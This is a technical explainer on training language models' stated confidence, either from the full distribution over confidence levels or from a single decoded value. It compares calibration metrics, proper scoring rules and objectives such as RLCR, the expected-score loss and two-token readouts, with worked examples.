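# Training language model confidence on the full output distribution or on a single decoded value

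## How a language model states a confidence and what can be read from it

A language model can answer a question and then state how likely the answer is to be right, for instance by writing "Confidence: 80%". Researchers call this verbalized confidence. People and programs use the number to decide whether to accept an answer, pass the question to a stronger model or ask a human. For this to work, about four in five of the answers marked 80% should be correct. Language models generally state confidences that are too high, so researchers have started to train the stated confidence directly. Before a model writes a number, it computes a probability for every number it could write. A training objective can score that whole set of probabilities or only the number the model writes.

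### Tokens, logits and decoding

A language model reads and writes tokens: words, pieces of words, digits and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. At each step the network computes one real-valued score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example of converting logits to probabilities, using a toy vocabulary of four words that might follow "So long and thanks for". Logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

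Decoding picks one token from this distribution. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "all". Sampled decoding draws at random according to the probabilities, so "that" turns up in about one run in twelve. Lowering the temperature $\tau$ brings sampling closer to greedy decoding. The model divides the logits by $\tau$ before the softmax, so a small $\tau$ sharpens the distribution. In the toy example, the probability of "all" rises to 0.59 at $\tau = 0.5$ and to 0.95 at $\tau = 0.1$. After decoding, the model appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the computation for the next one.

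The finished text contains only the chosen tokens. Anyone who runs the model can also save the probabilities of the tokens not chosen, but *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) points out that most deployed models do not expose them.

### The place where the model states its confidence

The prompt usually specifies the format in which a model states its confidence. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) prompted the model to give a guess and a probability, each after its own label. In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) had the model solve the problem, write an analysis of where the solution might be wrong, and then state its confidence as a decimal number.

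Confidence levels are the values that a model may report. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses two sets of levels, the percentages from 0 to 100 and the digits from 0 to 9. Levels can also be words. A prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers ten phrases, each with a probability range, such as "Likely" for 0.6 to 0.7 and "Almost certain" for 0.9 to 1.0. Mathematically, each level must only have a numerical value and a token or short string that stands for it.

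When the model reaches the place for the number, it computes logits for the entire vocabulary, as it does everywhere else. Li and colleagues pick out the logits $f_0, \dots, f_N$ of the tokens that stand for levels and apply the softmax to those alone:

$$q_i = \frac{e^{f_i}}{\sum_{j=0}^{N} e^{f_j}}$$

The result is the confidence distribution. Renormalizing this way discards any probability the model gave to tokens that are not levels, such as a line break or the start of a sentence. This is harmless while the discarded share is small.

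Things get slightly messier when a number takes several tokens, because the levels then no longer sit side by side in one softmax. For numbers with one decimal place, Fan and colleagues read two positions. At the first they take the probabilities $\hat p_0$ and $\hat p_1$ of the digits 0 and 1. At the position after the decimal point they take the average digit $\mathbb{E}[d]$. The average confidence is then

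$$\hat p_1 \cdot 1 + \hat p_0 \cdot \frac{\mathbb{E}[d]}{10}$$

With $\hat p_0 = 0.95$ and an average digit of 7, the formula gives 0.05 + 0.665 = 0.715. It does not cover a second decimal place, as in 0.85. Phrases pose the same difficulty, which Kumaran and colleagues avoided by rewording their prompt so that every phrase began with a different token and the first token identified the confidence level.

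Now take a model that has just answered a question and gives probability 0.1 to the level 0.2, probability 0.3 to the level 0.6 and probability 0.6 to the level 0.9. A readout is a rule that turns such a distribution into one reported number, and different readouts give different numbers here. The greedy value is 0.9. A sampled value is 0.9 in six runs out of ten, 0.6 in three and 0.2 in one. The expected confidence, which averages the levels with their probabilities as weights, is

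$$0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.74$$

and 0.74 is not a level that this model could have written. Temperature matters too. At $\tau = 0.7$ the same logits give probabilities of about 0.05, 0.26 and 0.69, and the expected confidence climbs to 0.79. These details vary between publications: Li and colleagues decode greedily when they evaluate their trained models, while Fan and colleagues sample at a temperature of 0.7. So "the stated confidence" in one paper is not quite the same quantity as in the other.

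The full distribution can be as overconfident as the written number. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a model on a scale where 5 meant certain, using scenarios in which the right response was to express uncertainty. The model expressed certainty in 80% of them, and most of the average probability was also on the token "5". Reading confidence from such a distribution instead of from the written number would do little to reduce the overconfidence.

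### The probability of the answer is a different quantity

The answer's tokens also have probabilities, which are easy to confuse with the confidence distribution. A model might give the token "Canberra" a probability of 0.97 when it names the capital of Australia. That number measures how predictable the wording is at that point. A correct answer with several natural phrasings has its probability split among them, and a wrong answer can be very predictable.

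An answer's token probability also depends heavily on the text before it. Kim and Kang took answers from five open models on four question sets and measured the token probabilities of the same answers after different prompts. The average was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers. Reasoning models tend to settle on an answer during the reasoning and then copy it out. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) observe in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that this inflates the probability of the final answer's tokens.

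Stated confidence seems to come from somewhere in the network other than the answer-token probabilities. Working mainly with Google's Gemma 3 27B, Kumaran and colleagues found that six measures of those probabilities together explained only 10% of the variance in stated confidence, while the network's internal activations at the line break after the answer explained 38%. When they transferred activations at that line break from a question with low stated confidence to one with high stated confidence, the second question's confidence fell. They propose that the network evaluates the answer right after finishing it, stores the result at that position, and retrieves it when stating its confidence. The evidence comes from a handful of open models, but it fits the view that stated confidence reflects more than how fluently the model produced the answer.

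Methods that train stated confidence therefore work with the confidence distribution or with the decoded value, the single level that the model writes out.

### Calibration and discrimination

The confidence reported on answer $j$ is $c_j$, and $y_j$ is 1 if that answer is correct and 0 otherwise. A model is calibrated if, among all answers it gives with confidence $c$, a fraction $c$ are correct. Discrimination is how well confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, and a model can have either property without the other.

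The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), which made it the standard metric for neural networks, sorts predictions into $M$ bins of equal width by their confidence and compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

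Here $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$ and $n$ is the total number of answers. Ten bins is the common choice, and a score of zero is perfect.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, again with zero as the best value:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(c_j - y_j)^2$$

For discrimination the standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The name comes from a plot of true positives against false positives over all possible thresholds, but there is a simpler way to compute it, which *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) gives: form every pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, and count the share in which the correct answer has the higher confidence, with half credit for ties. With $n_1$ correct and $n_0$ incorrect answers,

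$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_1 n_0}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}\ \sum_{j:\,y_j=0}\Bigl(\mathbb{1}[c_i > c_j] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{1}[c_i = c_j]\Bigr)$$

An AUROC of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving all of them would leave it unchanged but could make ECE much worse.

ECE and AUROC can disagree about which confidences are better, as an example with ten answers shows. Suppose a model reports 0.9 on five answers, of which four are correct, 0.6 on three answers, of which two are correct, and 0.2 on two answers, both incorrect. Its accuracy is 0.6. The calibration gaps in the three occupied bins are 0.1, 0.067 and 0.2, which gives an ECE of 0.11. There are 24 pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer, and the correct one has the higher confidence in 19 of them, counting ties as half, so AUROC is 0.79.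 If the model had reported 0.6 on all ten answers, its ECE would improve to 0, but its AUROC would fall to 0.5.

| Reports on ten answers, six of them correct | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, as described | 0.11 | 0.161 | 0.79 |
| 0.6 every time | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |

The constant report has a perfect ECE but is useless for telling good answers from bad ones. *CALIBER* (2026) and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) both warn against relying on ECE alone for this reason. The Brier score ranks the two models the other way round, because it measures how close each confidence is to the outcome for that answer and so mixes calibration with discrimination. For a constant report $q$ and accuracy $a$, the Brier score is $q^2 + a(1-2q)$. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026)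 uses this formula to show that when $q$ is above one half, the score improves whenever accuracy does, even if the model's confidence behaviour has not changed.

Near-constant reports do occur. Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several passages, and rewarded it for correctness alone. The trained model was right 63% of the time and had an ECE of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. Those are the figures that a model would get by writing 100% after every answer. On the same answers, the average probability of the answer's own tokens reached an AUROC of 0.72, the highest of any method in the comparison, alongside an ECE of 0.36. It ranked the answers fairly well and was badly wrong about how many were correct. (Less extreme versions of the constant report, in which nearly all confidences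 fall on a few levels, are common enough to have a name, collapse.)

### Proper scoring rules

To train confidence, one needs a score that a model cannot improve by misreporting. Meteorologists met this problem first. Glenn Brier proposed the squared score in 1950 for weather forecasts, and Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Brier as the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". A scoring rule assigns a penalty $S(c, y)$ to a reported probability $c$ once the outcome $y$ is known. It is proper if the true probability $\eta$ achieves the lowest expected penalty, and strictly proper if no other report does as well:

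$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\eta}\,[S(\eta, y)] \le \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\eta}\,[S(c, y)] \quad \text{for every } c$$

For the squared score the proof takes one line. If an answer is correct with probability $\eta$, the expected penalty of reporting $c$ is

$$\eta(1-c)^2 + (1-\eta)c^2 = (c-\eta)^2 + \eta(1-\eta)$$

The last term does not depend on the reported confidence $c$, and the squared term is zero only when $c = \eta$. With $\eta = 0.7$, honestly reporting 0.7 gives an average loss of 0.21, while inflating the report to 0.9 gives 0.25.

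Many reasonable-looking scores fail the test. If the absolute difference $|c - y|$ replaces the square, the expected penalty becomes $\eta + c(1 - 2\eta)$, which is linear in $c$. With $\eta = 0.7$, an honest report of 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.42, while a report of 1 has an expected penalty of only 0.30. Training on this score would therefore push the model to report a confidence of 1 whenever an answer was more likely right than wrong.

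The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. It equals $-\log c$ for a correct answer and $-\log(1-c)$ for an incorrect one, so the score for an incorrect answer grows without limit as $c$ approaches 1. With this sign, lower scores are better, as a loss requires. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, use the opposite convention, which suits a reward.

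### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples of the output that its developers want. At each position, the model receives the correct text so far and computes its distribution over the next token. The standard loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually comes next. In the running example, the model gave the confidence level 0.6 a probability of 0.3, so if the training text has 0.6 as the confidence, the loss at that position is $-\ln 0.3 \approx 1.20$. The loss is a differentiable function of the logits, so the training program can compute how to change each parameter to reduce it. Choosing the target number is harder, because nobody knows the true probability that a particular answer is right. Li and colleagues list substitutes that earlier methods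 used, including the model's average accuracy on similar questions and the agreement between several of its answers.

Reinforcement learning needs no target text. The model samples a complete response, a program or another model assigns it a numerical reward, and the update raises or lowers the probability of the sampled tokens depending on that reward. In mathematics and programming, a checker can verify the answer, so the usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and Damani and colleagues say this is why RLVR encourages overconfidence.

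Most reinforcement learning on stated confidence uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO does without that network and compares responses with one another. For each question the model samples a group of $G$ responses with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and each response receives an advantage

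$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean reward of the group and $\text{std}(r)$ its standard deviation. Suppose that six of eight responses are correct. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of about +0.58 and each incorrect one about −1.73. If all eight are correct, every advantage is zero and the group produces no update.

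The algorithm then maximizes, averaged over all tokens, the quantity

$$\min\bigl(\rho\,\hat A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_i\bigr)$$

where $\rho$ is the ratio of the token's probability under the current model to its probability when the model sampled the response. The clipping removes the incentive to move that ratio far from 1 in a single round; Fan and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.2. In standard GRPO all tokens of a response share the same advantage, so the digits of a stated confidence receive the same credit or blame as the reasoning and the answer before them.

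## The training objectives written out

All the objectives below apply where the model states its confidence. The value of level $i$ is $v_i$, its probability is $q_i$, and the expected confidence is $\bar c = \sum_i q_i v_i$. As before, $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The running example has probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 on the levels 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, and we assume here that the answer is wrong.

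### Cross-entropy toward one target level

Supervised fine-tuning toward a chosen target level $k$ minimizes the cross-entropy

$$L_{\text{CE}} = -\log q_k$$

*Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 on arithmetic questions with targets of this sort. The target was GPT-3's accuracy on each type of question, so all questions of one type shared a target whether or not GPT-3 answered a particular one correctly. One version replaced the number with one of five words, each covering a range of 0.2.

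Standard fine-tuning takes the softmax over the whole vocabulary, not only over the levels. If $s$ is the total probability of all the levels, the token for level $k$ has probability $s\,q_k$, and the loss becomes $-\log q_k - \log s$. The $-\log s$ term trains the model to write a confidence level rather than another token. A loss computed from the $q_i$ alone lacks this term, which may be why Li and colleagues needed to add an ordinary fine-tuning loss when they trained a Llama model. Without it, the model sometimes left out its confidence.

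Cross-entropy uses the whole distribution, since raising one probability in a softmax lowers the others. But its formula doesn't include the values $v_i$, so the loss doesn't reflect how far the other levels are from the target. Suppose the target in the running example is 0.2. The loss is $-\ln 0.1 \approx 2.30$. If the other two probabilities are swapped, so that 0.6 has probability 0.6 and 0.9 has probability 0.3, the expected confidence drops from 0.74 to 0.65, which is closer to the target, but the loss is still 2.30. *Just how sure are you?* (Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues, 2026), a study of questions about medical images, makes the same criticism, that cross-entropy treats all mismatches between tokens equally.

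### The sampled-value reward

Reinforcement learning usually scores only the level that the model wrote. Damani and colleagues call their version reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). With $\hat v$ for the sampled level, the reward is

$$R = y - (\hat v - y)^2$$

The first term rewards a correct answer and the second subtracts the Brier penalty. The wrong answer in the running example gets a reward of −0.81 if the model writes a confidence of 0.9, −0.36 if it writes 0.6 and −0.04 if it writes 0.2. A correct answer would get 0.99, 0.84 and 0.36 at the same confidences. The reward is never below 0 for a correct answer or above 0 for a wrong one, at any confidence. *RL-ARC* (2026) combines correctness and the Brier penalty in the same way, and also has the model state a confidence in its reasoning.

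The two terms need not share one reward. DCPO, a method that Fan and colleagues use as a baseline, rewards the reasoning with $y$ alone and rewards the confidence with

$$R_{\text{conf}} = -\,\lvert \hat v - t\rvert, \qquad t = \lambda\,\bar y_{\text{group}} + (1-\lambda)\,y$$

where $\bar y_{\text{group}}$ is the share of correct responses in the group that the model sampled for the question. If six of eight responses are correct and $\lambda = 0.5$, the target is 0.875 for a correct response and 0.375 for a wrong one. The penalty and the target differ from RLCR's, but the reward still depends on a single written value.

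### The expected-score loss

Li and colleagues score every level that the model could have written and weight each score by its probability. They call the result the tokenized Brier score:

$$L_{\text{ES}} = \sum_i q_i\,(y - v_i)^2$$

For the wrong answer in the running example,

$$0.1 \times 0.04 + 0.3 \times 0.36 + 0.6 \times 0.81 = 0.598$$

This looks quite different from a reward that depends on one sampled number. But the model samples level $i$ with probability $q_i$, and level $i$ then costs $(v_i - y)^2$. The average Brier penalty over many samples is therefore

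$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat v \sim q}\bigl[(\hat v - y)^2\bigr] = \sum_i q_i\,(v_i - y)^2 = L_{\text{ES}}$$

So the Brier penalty in RLCR and the tokenized Brier score are the same objective at the place where the model states its confidence. One program estimates the average from samples, while the other computes it exactly. The additional $y$ in the RLCR reward makes no difference at this point, because the answer is already on the page when the model chooses its confidence. (It does matter for the reasoning and the answer, which RLCR trains with the same reward.)

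The equality holds only if the model samples at the temperature used to compute the $q_i$ and the levels cover everything it might write as its confidence. If one response in fifty contains no readable number, the reward needs a rule for that case, and the expected-score loss does not include that rule. The equality also fails under greedy decoding, because the model in the running example would always write 0.9 and the penalty would always be 0.81.

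The target does not have to be 0 or 1. Senoglu and colleagues had a model answer each question ten times and used the fraction of correct answers, $a$, in place of $y$. For a fixed confidence distribution this changes less than one might expect. Averaging the ordinary loss over the ten outcomes gives

$$a\sum_i q_i(1-v_i)^2 + (1-a)\sum_i q_i v_i^2 = \sum_i q_i(a - v_i)^2 + a(1-a)$$

and the last term does not depend on the model's confidence. With seven correct answers out of ten, the running example has an average loss of 0.262 against single outcomes and 0.052 against the fraction. The difference is $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$, a constant that has no effect on training. The fraction makes the target less noisy, at the cost of generating ten answers per question.

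Senoglu and colleagues also add what they call an anchor loss, which has the same form but a fixed target of 0.5. They intend it to stop the model from drifting to extreme confidences. With weights $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$, the two losses combine into one:

$$\lambda\sum_i q_i(a-v_i)^2 + (1-\lambda)\sum_i q_i\bigl(\tfrac12-v_i\bigr)^2 = \sum_i q_i(t-v_i)^2 + \text{constant}, \qquad t = \lambda a + \frac{1-\lambda}{2}$$

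The anchor is therefore equivalent to moving every target toward one half. At $\lambda = 0.7$, the value used in one configuration, a question that the model answers correctly 90% of the time has a target of 0.78. This discourages extreme reports, but the combined loss no longer has the measured accuracy as its target.

The expected-score loss can be interpreted geometrically using a Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must move along the number line, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. *Fine-Tuning a Time Series Foundation Model with Wasserstein Loss* (2024) notes that the formula simplifies when the target is a single value, because all the probability must move to that value. If each move is counted as the amount of probability times the square of the distance, the total is exactly $\sum_i q_i(y-v_i)^2$.

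### The score of the mean

Instead of averaging the scores, one can average the levels first and score the result:

$$L_{\text{mean}} = (y - \bar c)^2 = \Bigl(y - \sum_i q_i v_i\Bigr)^2$$

The idea comes from broader work on language models that output numbers. *Better Autoregressive Regression with LLMs via Regression-Aware Fine-Tuning* (Lukasik, Meng and colleagues, 2025) addresses problems where the correct output is a real number. *REAL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines its loss for the digits 0 to 9 as the squared difference between the correct score and the probability-weighted average digit, plus a cross-entropy term with an adjustable weight. The paper keeps this combination for reinforcement learning.

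The two ways of averaging are related by an identity. Write $y - v_i$ as $(y - \bar c) + (\bar c - v_i)$ and expand the square:

$$\sum_i q_i(y-v_i)^2 = (y-\bar c)^2 + 2(y-\bar c)\sum_i q_i(\bar c - v_i) + \sum_i q_i(\bar c - v_i)^2$$

The middle sum is zero because $\bar c$ is the mean of the levels, and the last sum is the variance of the confidence distribution. So

$$L_{\text{ES}} = L_{\text{mean}} + \text{Var}(q)$$

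For the wrong answer in the running example this is $0.598 = 0.5476 + 0.0504$. Here are the same quantities for both outcomes:

| Score in the running example | Answer wrong | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy value, 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Expected-score loss | 0.598 | 0.118 |
| Score of the mean | 0.5476 | 0.0676 |
| Variance | 0.0504 | 0.0504 |

The variance is the same in both columns because it depends on how widely the model spreads its probability over the levels, not on whether the answer is right. The expected-score loss includes this variance as a penalty for spread, but the score of the mean does not. The greedy value's loss is the largest of the three when the answer is wrong and the smallest when the answer is correct.

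Fan and colleagues derive the identity for sampled confidences and call the variance a "tax" that applies as long as the model's reports are random. They note that, by Jensen's inequality, every strictly convex loss has a similar tax, but it equals the variance only for the squared loss. In the running example, the logarithmic score for a wrong answer averages 1.68 over the levels, while the score of the mean is 1.35, a gap of 0.33. For a correct answer the gap is 0.08. If 0 and 1 are among the levels, the averaged logarithmic score is infinite for every answer, since a softmax gives every level some probability, but the logarithmic score of the mean stays finite.

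*Beyond Token-level Supervision* (2025) describes two versions of a "number token loss" for number prediction that differ in much the same way. One squares the difference between the correct number and the expected number. The other averages the absolute difference from the correct number over the model's distribution. Suppose the correct digit is 5 and the model splits its probability evenly between 4 and 6. The expected digit is 5, so the squared version is 0, even though the model never writes a 5. The averaged version is 1, because 4 and 6 are each off by 1.

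Some training signals can only use the mean. Senoglu and colleagues wanted a model's confidence to fall when they replaced a medical image with a black one, by as much as its accuracy fell. For two conditions $j$ and $k$ they add the loss

$$L_{\text{align}} = \bigl[(\bar c_j - \bar c_k) - (a_j - a_k)\bigr]^2$$

If accuracy drops from 0.8 to 0.3 without the image, this loss is zero when the expected confidence also drops by 0.5. Comparing the two conditions requires one number from each, and the expected confidence is differentiable. The complete objective therefore combines an expected-score loss with a loss on expected confidences.

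### The two-token readout

A model can also express confidence without any numerals. Fan and colleagues add two reserved tokens to the vocabulary, one for "high" and one for "low", and define the confidence as their relative probability:

$$c = \frac{p_H}{p_H + p_L} = \sigma(z_H - z_L)$$

Here $z_H$ and $z_L$ are the logits and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the logistic function. Their method, CREDO, trains $c$ with the squared loss

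$$L_{\text{sq}} = (c - t)^2, \qquad t = \gamma\,y + (1-\gamma)\,\bar y_{\text{group}}$$

With $\gamma = 1$, the target is the outcome alone. They use $\gamma = 0.5$, which blends in the share of correct responses to the same question, as DCPO does.

The readout itself is older. Chuang, Sarma and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens*, had a model answer training questions, then appended a "confident" token to each correct answer and an "unconfident" token to each wrong one. They fine-tuned the model on these texts with the usual next-token loss. They left the wrong answers themselves out of the loss, so that the model would learn to mark them as doubtful without learning to give them. At the position of the confidence token, the loss is the logarithmic score

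$$L_{\log} = -y\log c - (1-y)\log(1-c)$$

plus the term $-\log s$ from above, where $s$ is now the total probability of the two tokens.

This loss is also cross-entropy, but the earlier objection no longer applies. With eleven levels, the loss at a given target probability is the same however the remaining probability is spread over the ten wrong levels, whereas with two tokens there is only one wrong token. The outcome of each answer determines which token is right, so no one has to estimate a target level.

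The notation for many levels also covers the two-token case. If "low" has the value 0 and "high" the value 1, the expected confidence is exactly $c$. The squared loss with $\gamma = 1$ is then the score of the mean on a two-level scale. If $c = 0.74$ and the answer is wrong, the loss is 0.5476, as in the running example.

On this scale it matters a great deal which average one takes. The variance is $c(1-c)$, and the expected-score loss for a wrong answer is

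$$c^2 + c(1-c) = c$$

The loss is $1-c$ for a correct answer and $c$ for an incorrect one. This is the absolute difference $\lvert c - y\rvert$, the improper score from the previous section. On a fine scale, a model can avoid the variance by concentrating its probability on one intermediate level, but a scale with only two levels has no intermediate level.

### What is minimized and how the gradient is obtained

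Deciding whether to train on the full distribution or on a decoded value involves two separate choices. The first is which quantity to minimize, such as the expected score or the score of the mean. The second is how to compute the gradient of that quantity, either exactly by differentiation or approximately from sampled outputs and their rewards.

The Brier penalty in RLCR and the tokenized Brier score optimize the same quantity but differ in how its gradient is obtained. The tokenized Brier score and CREDO's squared loss both have exact gradients but optimize different quantities. RLCR and CREDO differ in both respects, so comparing only those two methods cannot show which difference matters.

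The remaining combination, a score of the mean with sampled gradients, is possible too. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a scheme in which a model samples an option $a$ with probability $p_a$ and receives the reward

$$r_a = \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is right}] - p_a$$

The average update from this reward is half the negative gradient of the Brier score summed over the options. If the options are the tokens "high" and "low", and "high" is right when the answer is correct, the summed Brier score is $2(c-y)^2$, and half of its gradient is the gradient of the two-token squared loss. Sampling can therefore train the same quantity as CREDO's regression with $\gamma = 1$ if the reward includes the probability of the sampled token. A reward computed from the written value alone, like RLCR's, averages to an expected score.

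One objective can also use both kinds of gradient. Zhang and colleagues estimate the gradient for the reasoning from samples, because there are too many possible chains of reasoning to sum over. They compute the gradient for the final score exactly, because this requires summing over only ten digits.

### Written probabilities for several answers

*Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (Wang, Ma and Liu, 2025) proposes a different technique with a confusingly similar name, *verbalized probability distribution*. The model writes out several candidate answers and a probability for each, and the prompt requires the probabilities to sum to 1. For open questions, where the model cannot list every possibility, it includes "None of the above" to hold the remaining probability. The answer with the highest probability becomes the final answer.

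Such a distribution is over answers, while a confidence distribution is over confidence levels for one answer. When the running example gives the level 0.9 a probability of 0.6, the 0.6 is the probability of that confidence level, not of any answer being right. Each written probability is also a single value decoded from its own confidence distribution, which the method does not use.

For reinforcement learning, Wang, Ma and Liu take over the RLCR reward but give −1 to any response whose probabilities do not sum to 1. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, score every candidate. For $K$ answers with written confidences $\hat v_1, \dots, \hat v_K$ and outcomes $y_1, \dots, y_K$, their reward is

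$$R_{\text{multi}} = \sum_{j=1}^{K} y_j - \frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}(\hat v_j - y_j)^2$$

In one of their examples, the model lists tuberculosis at 0.40, pneumonia at 0.30 and bronchitis at 0.30 for a patient. If pneumonia alone is correct, the penalty is $(0.16 + 0.49 + 0.09)/3 \approx 0.25$ and the reward is about 0.75. With $K = 1$, the formula reduces to RLCR.

Considering alternatives seems to help with overconfidence. Wang, Ma and Liu used reinforcement learning to train two versions of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. On multiple-choice questions, the version that wrote a single confidence had an average ECE of 0.318, and the version that wrote a distribution had 0.180, at nearly the same accuracy. But both versions learned from decoded values, so the improvement comes from what the model has to write and isn't evidence for scoring the confidence distribution.

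### What each objective needs

A program can compute a sampled-value reward from the finished text and the outcome, without the logits, though updating the model still requires access to its parameters. The expected-score loss needs the logits of all the levels during training, but the trained model writes a number that users can read. The score of the mean and the two-token readout need probabilities both during and after training. A CREDO model writes only "high" or "low", so a user who wants a number such as 0.74 has to get it from the logits.

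| Objective | Loss or reward for one answer | What it reads | Differentiable in the logits? | What it needs access to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy toward level $k$ | $-\log q_k$ | The distribution, without the values of the levels | Yes | A target level for each answer |
| Sampled-value reward (RLCR) | $y - (\hat v - y)^2$ | One written value | No, but its average is | The text and the outcome |
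| Expected-score loss | $\sum_i q_i(y-v_i)^2$ | The distribution and the values | Yes | Logits of all levels in training; the outcome |
| Score of the mean | $(y-\bar c)^2$ | The expected confidence | Yes | Logits of all levels in training and use; the outcome |
| Two-token readout, squared loss | $(c-y)^2$ | The relative probability of two tokens | Yes | Logits of both tokens in training and use; the outcome |
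| Two-token readout, log loss | $-y\log c-(1-y)\log(1-c)$ | The relative probability of two tokens | Yes | Logits of both tokens in training and use; the outcome |
| Written probabilities for $K$ answers | $\sum_j y_j-\frac1K\sum_j(\hat v_j-y_j)^2$ | $K$ written values | No, but its average is | The text and the outcome of every candidate |

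## The order of confidence levels: when a near miss should cost less than a far one

Confidence levels lie on a scale. If the right confidence for an answer is 0.2, a model that writes 0.3 is nearly right and a model that writes 0.7 is far off. The softmax has no such scale built in, and "0.2", "0.3" and "0.7" are simply different symbols. Statisticians call labels without an order nominal and labels with an order ordinal. Zausinger, Pennig and colleagues (2024), in *Regress, Don’t Guess*, point out that cross-entropy assumes a nominal scale, and they see this as one reason why language models struggle with arithmetic. (How well confidence ranks one answer against another is a separate matter from the order of the levels.)

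### What cross-entropy leaves out

Take a scale with eleven levels, 0, 0.1, ..., 1, and a target of 0.2. Two models both give the target a probability of 0.6. The first puts the remaining 0.4 on the level 0.3, and the second puts it on 0.7. The cross-entropy is $-\ln 0.6 \approx 0.51$ for both. The expected-score loss is

$$0.4 \times (0.3-0.2)^2 = 0.004 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.4 \times (0.7-0.2)^2 = 0.1$$

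so the far miss costs 25 times as much as the near one. The gradient of cross-entropy has the same blind spot as its value. Training lowers the logit of the wrong level equally hard in both models, because the derivative for a wrong level is just its probability, here 0.4.

The objection is older than the work on stated confidence. *Class Distance Weighted Cross-Entropy Loss for Ulcerative Colitis Severity Estimation* (2022) raises it for grades of disease severity, where mistaking the most severe grade for the mildest is much worse than being off by one grade.

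### Does training on the distribution preserve the order?

Senoglu and colleagues write that their losses preserve the ordinal structure of the scale because they work on the softmax distribution and not on a single decoded value. Their losses do respect the order, but this can't be the reason. Cross-entropy also works on the softmax distribution, and it gives the two models above the same loss. A sampled-value reward uses only a decoded value, yet it still penalizes far misses more than near ones. With a target of 0.2, the squared penalty is 0.01 if the model writes 0.3 and 0.25 if it writes 0.7. The order enters through the values $v_i$ in the formula. The sampled penalty averages to the expected-score loss, so sampling loses no information about the order on average.

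The expected-score loss applies the penalty of every level in each update, while a sampled-value reward gives the penalty of only one level per response, so a single sample can't show how the levels compare. In the running example, the model gives the level 0.2 a probability of 0.1. If eight responses in a group all have this confidence distribution, the chance that none of them contains a 0.2 is $0.9^8 \approx 0.43$. When the answers are wrong, the rewards in a group without a 0.2 can show that 0.6 is better than 0.9, but not that 0.2 would have been better than either.

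*LoVeC* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) provides some direct evidence on what training does to the distribution. The researchers trained models to add a confidence from 0 to 10 after every sentence of a long answer. They trained one version by supervised fine-tuning with cross-entropy and another by GRPO, with a logarithmic reward computed from the written number. They then listed the fifteen most probable tokens where each model writes its confidence.

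After a correct sentence about King's College, Cambridge, the GRPO model's eleven most probable tokens were 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 0, in that order. The fine-tuned model's most probable token was also 10, but the next four were 0, 1, 4 and 8. After a false sentence about the program MiniGPT-4, the GRPO model's most probable level was 2, and the probabilities fell steadily on either side. The fine-tuned model's two most probable levels were 0 and 10.

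So the model trained on single written values ended up with the more orderly distribution. This comparison covers only two sentences, and the two models differ in their training algorithm as well as their loss. It also leaves out a model trained with the expected-score loss, which might have done just as well. Still, it shows that training on decoded values need not destroy the order.

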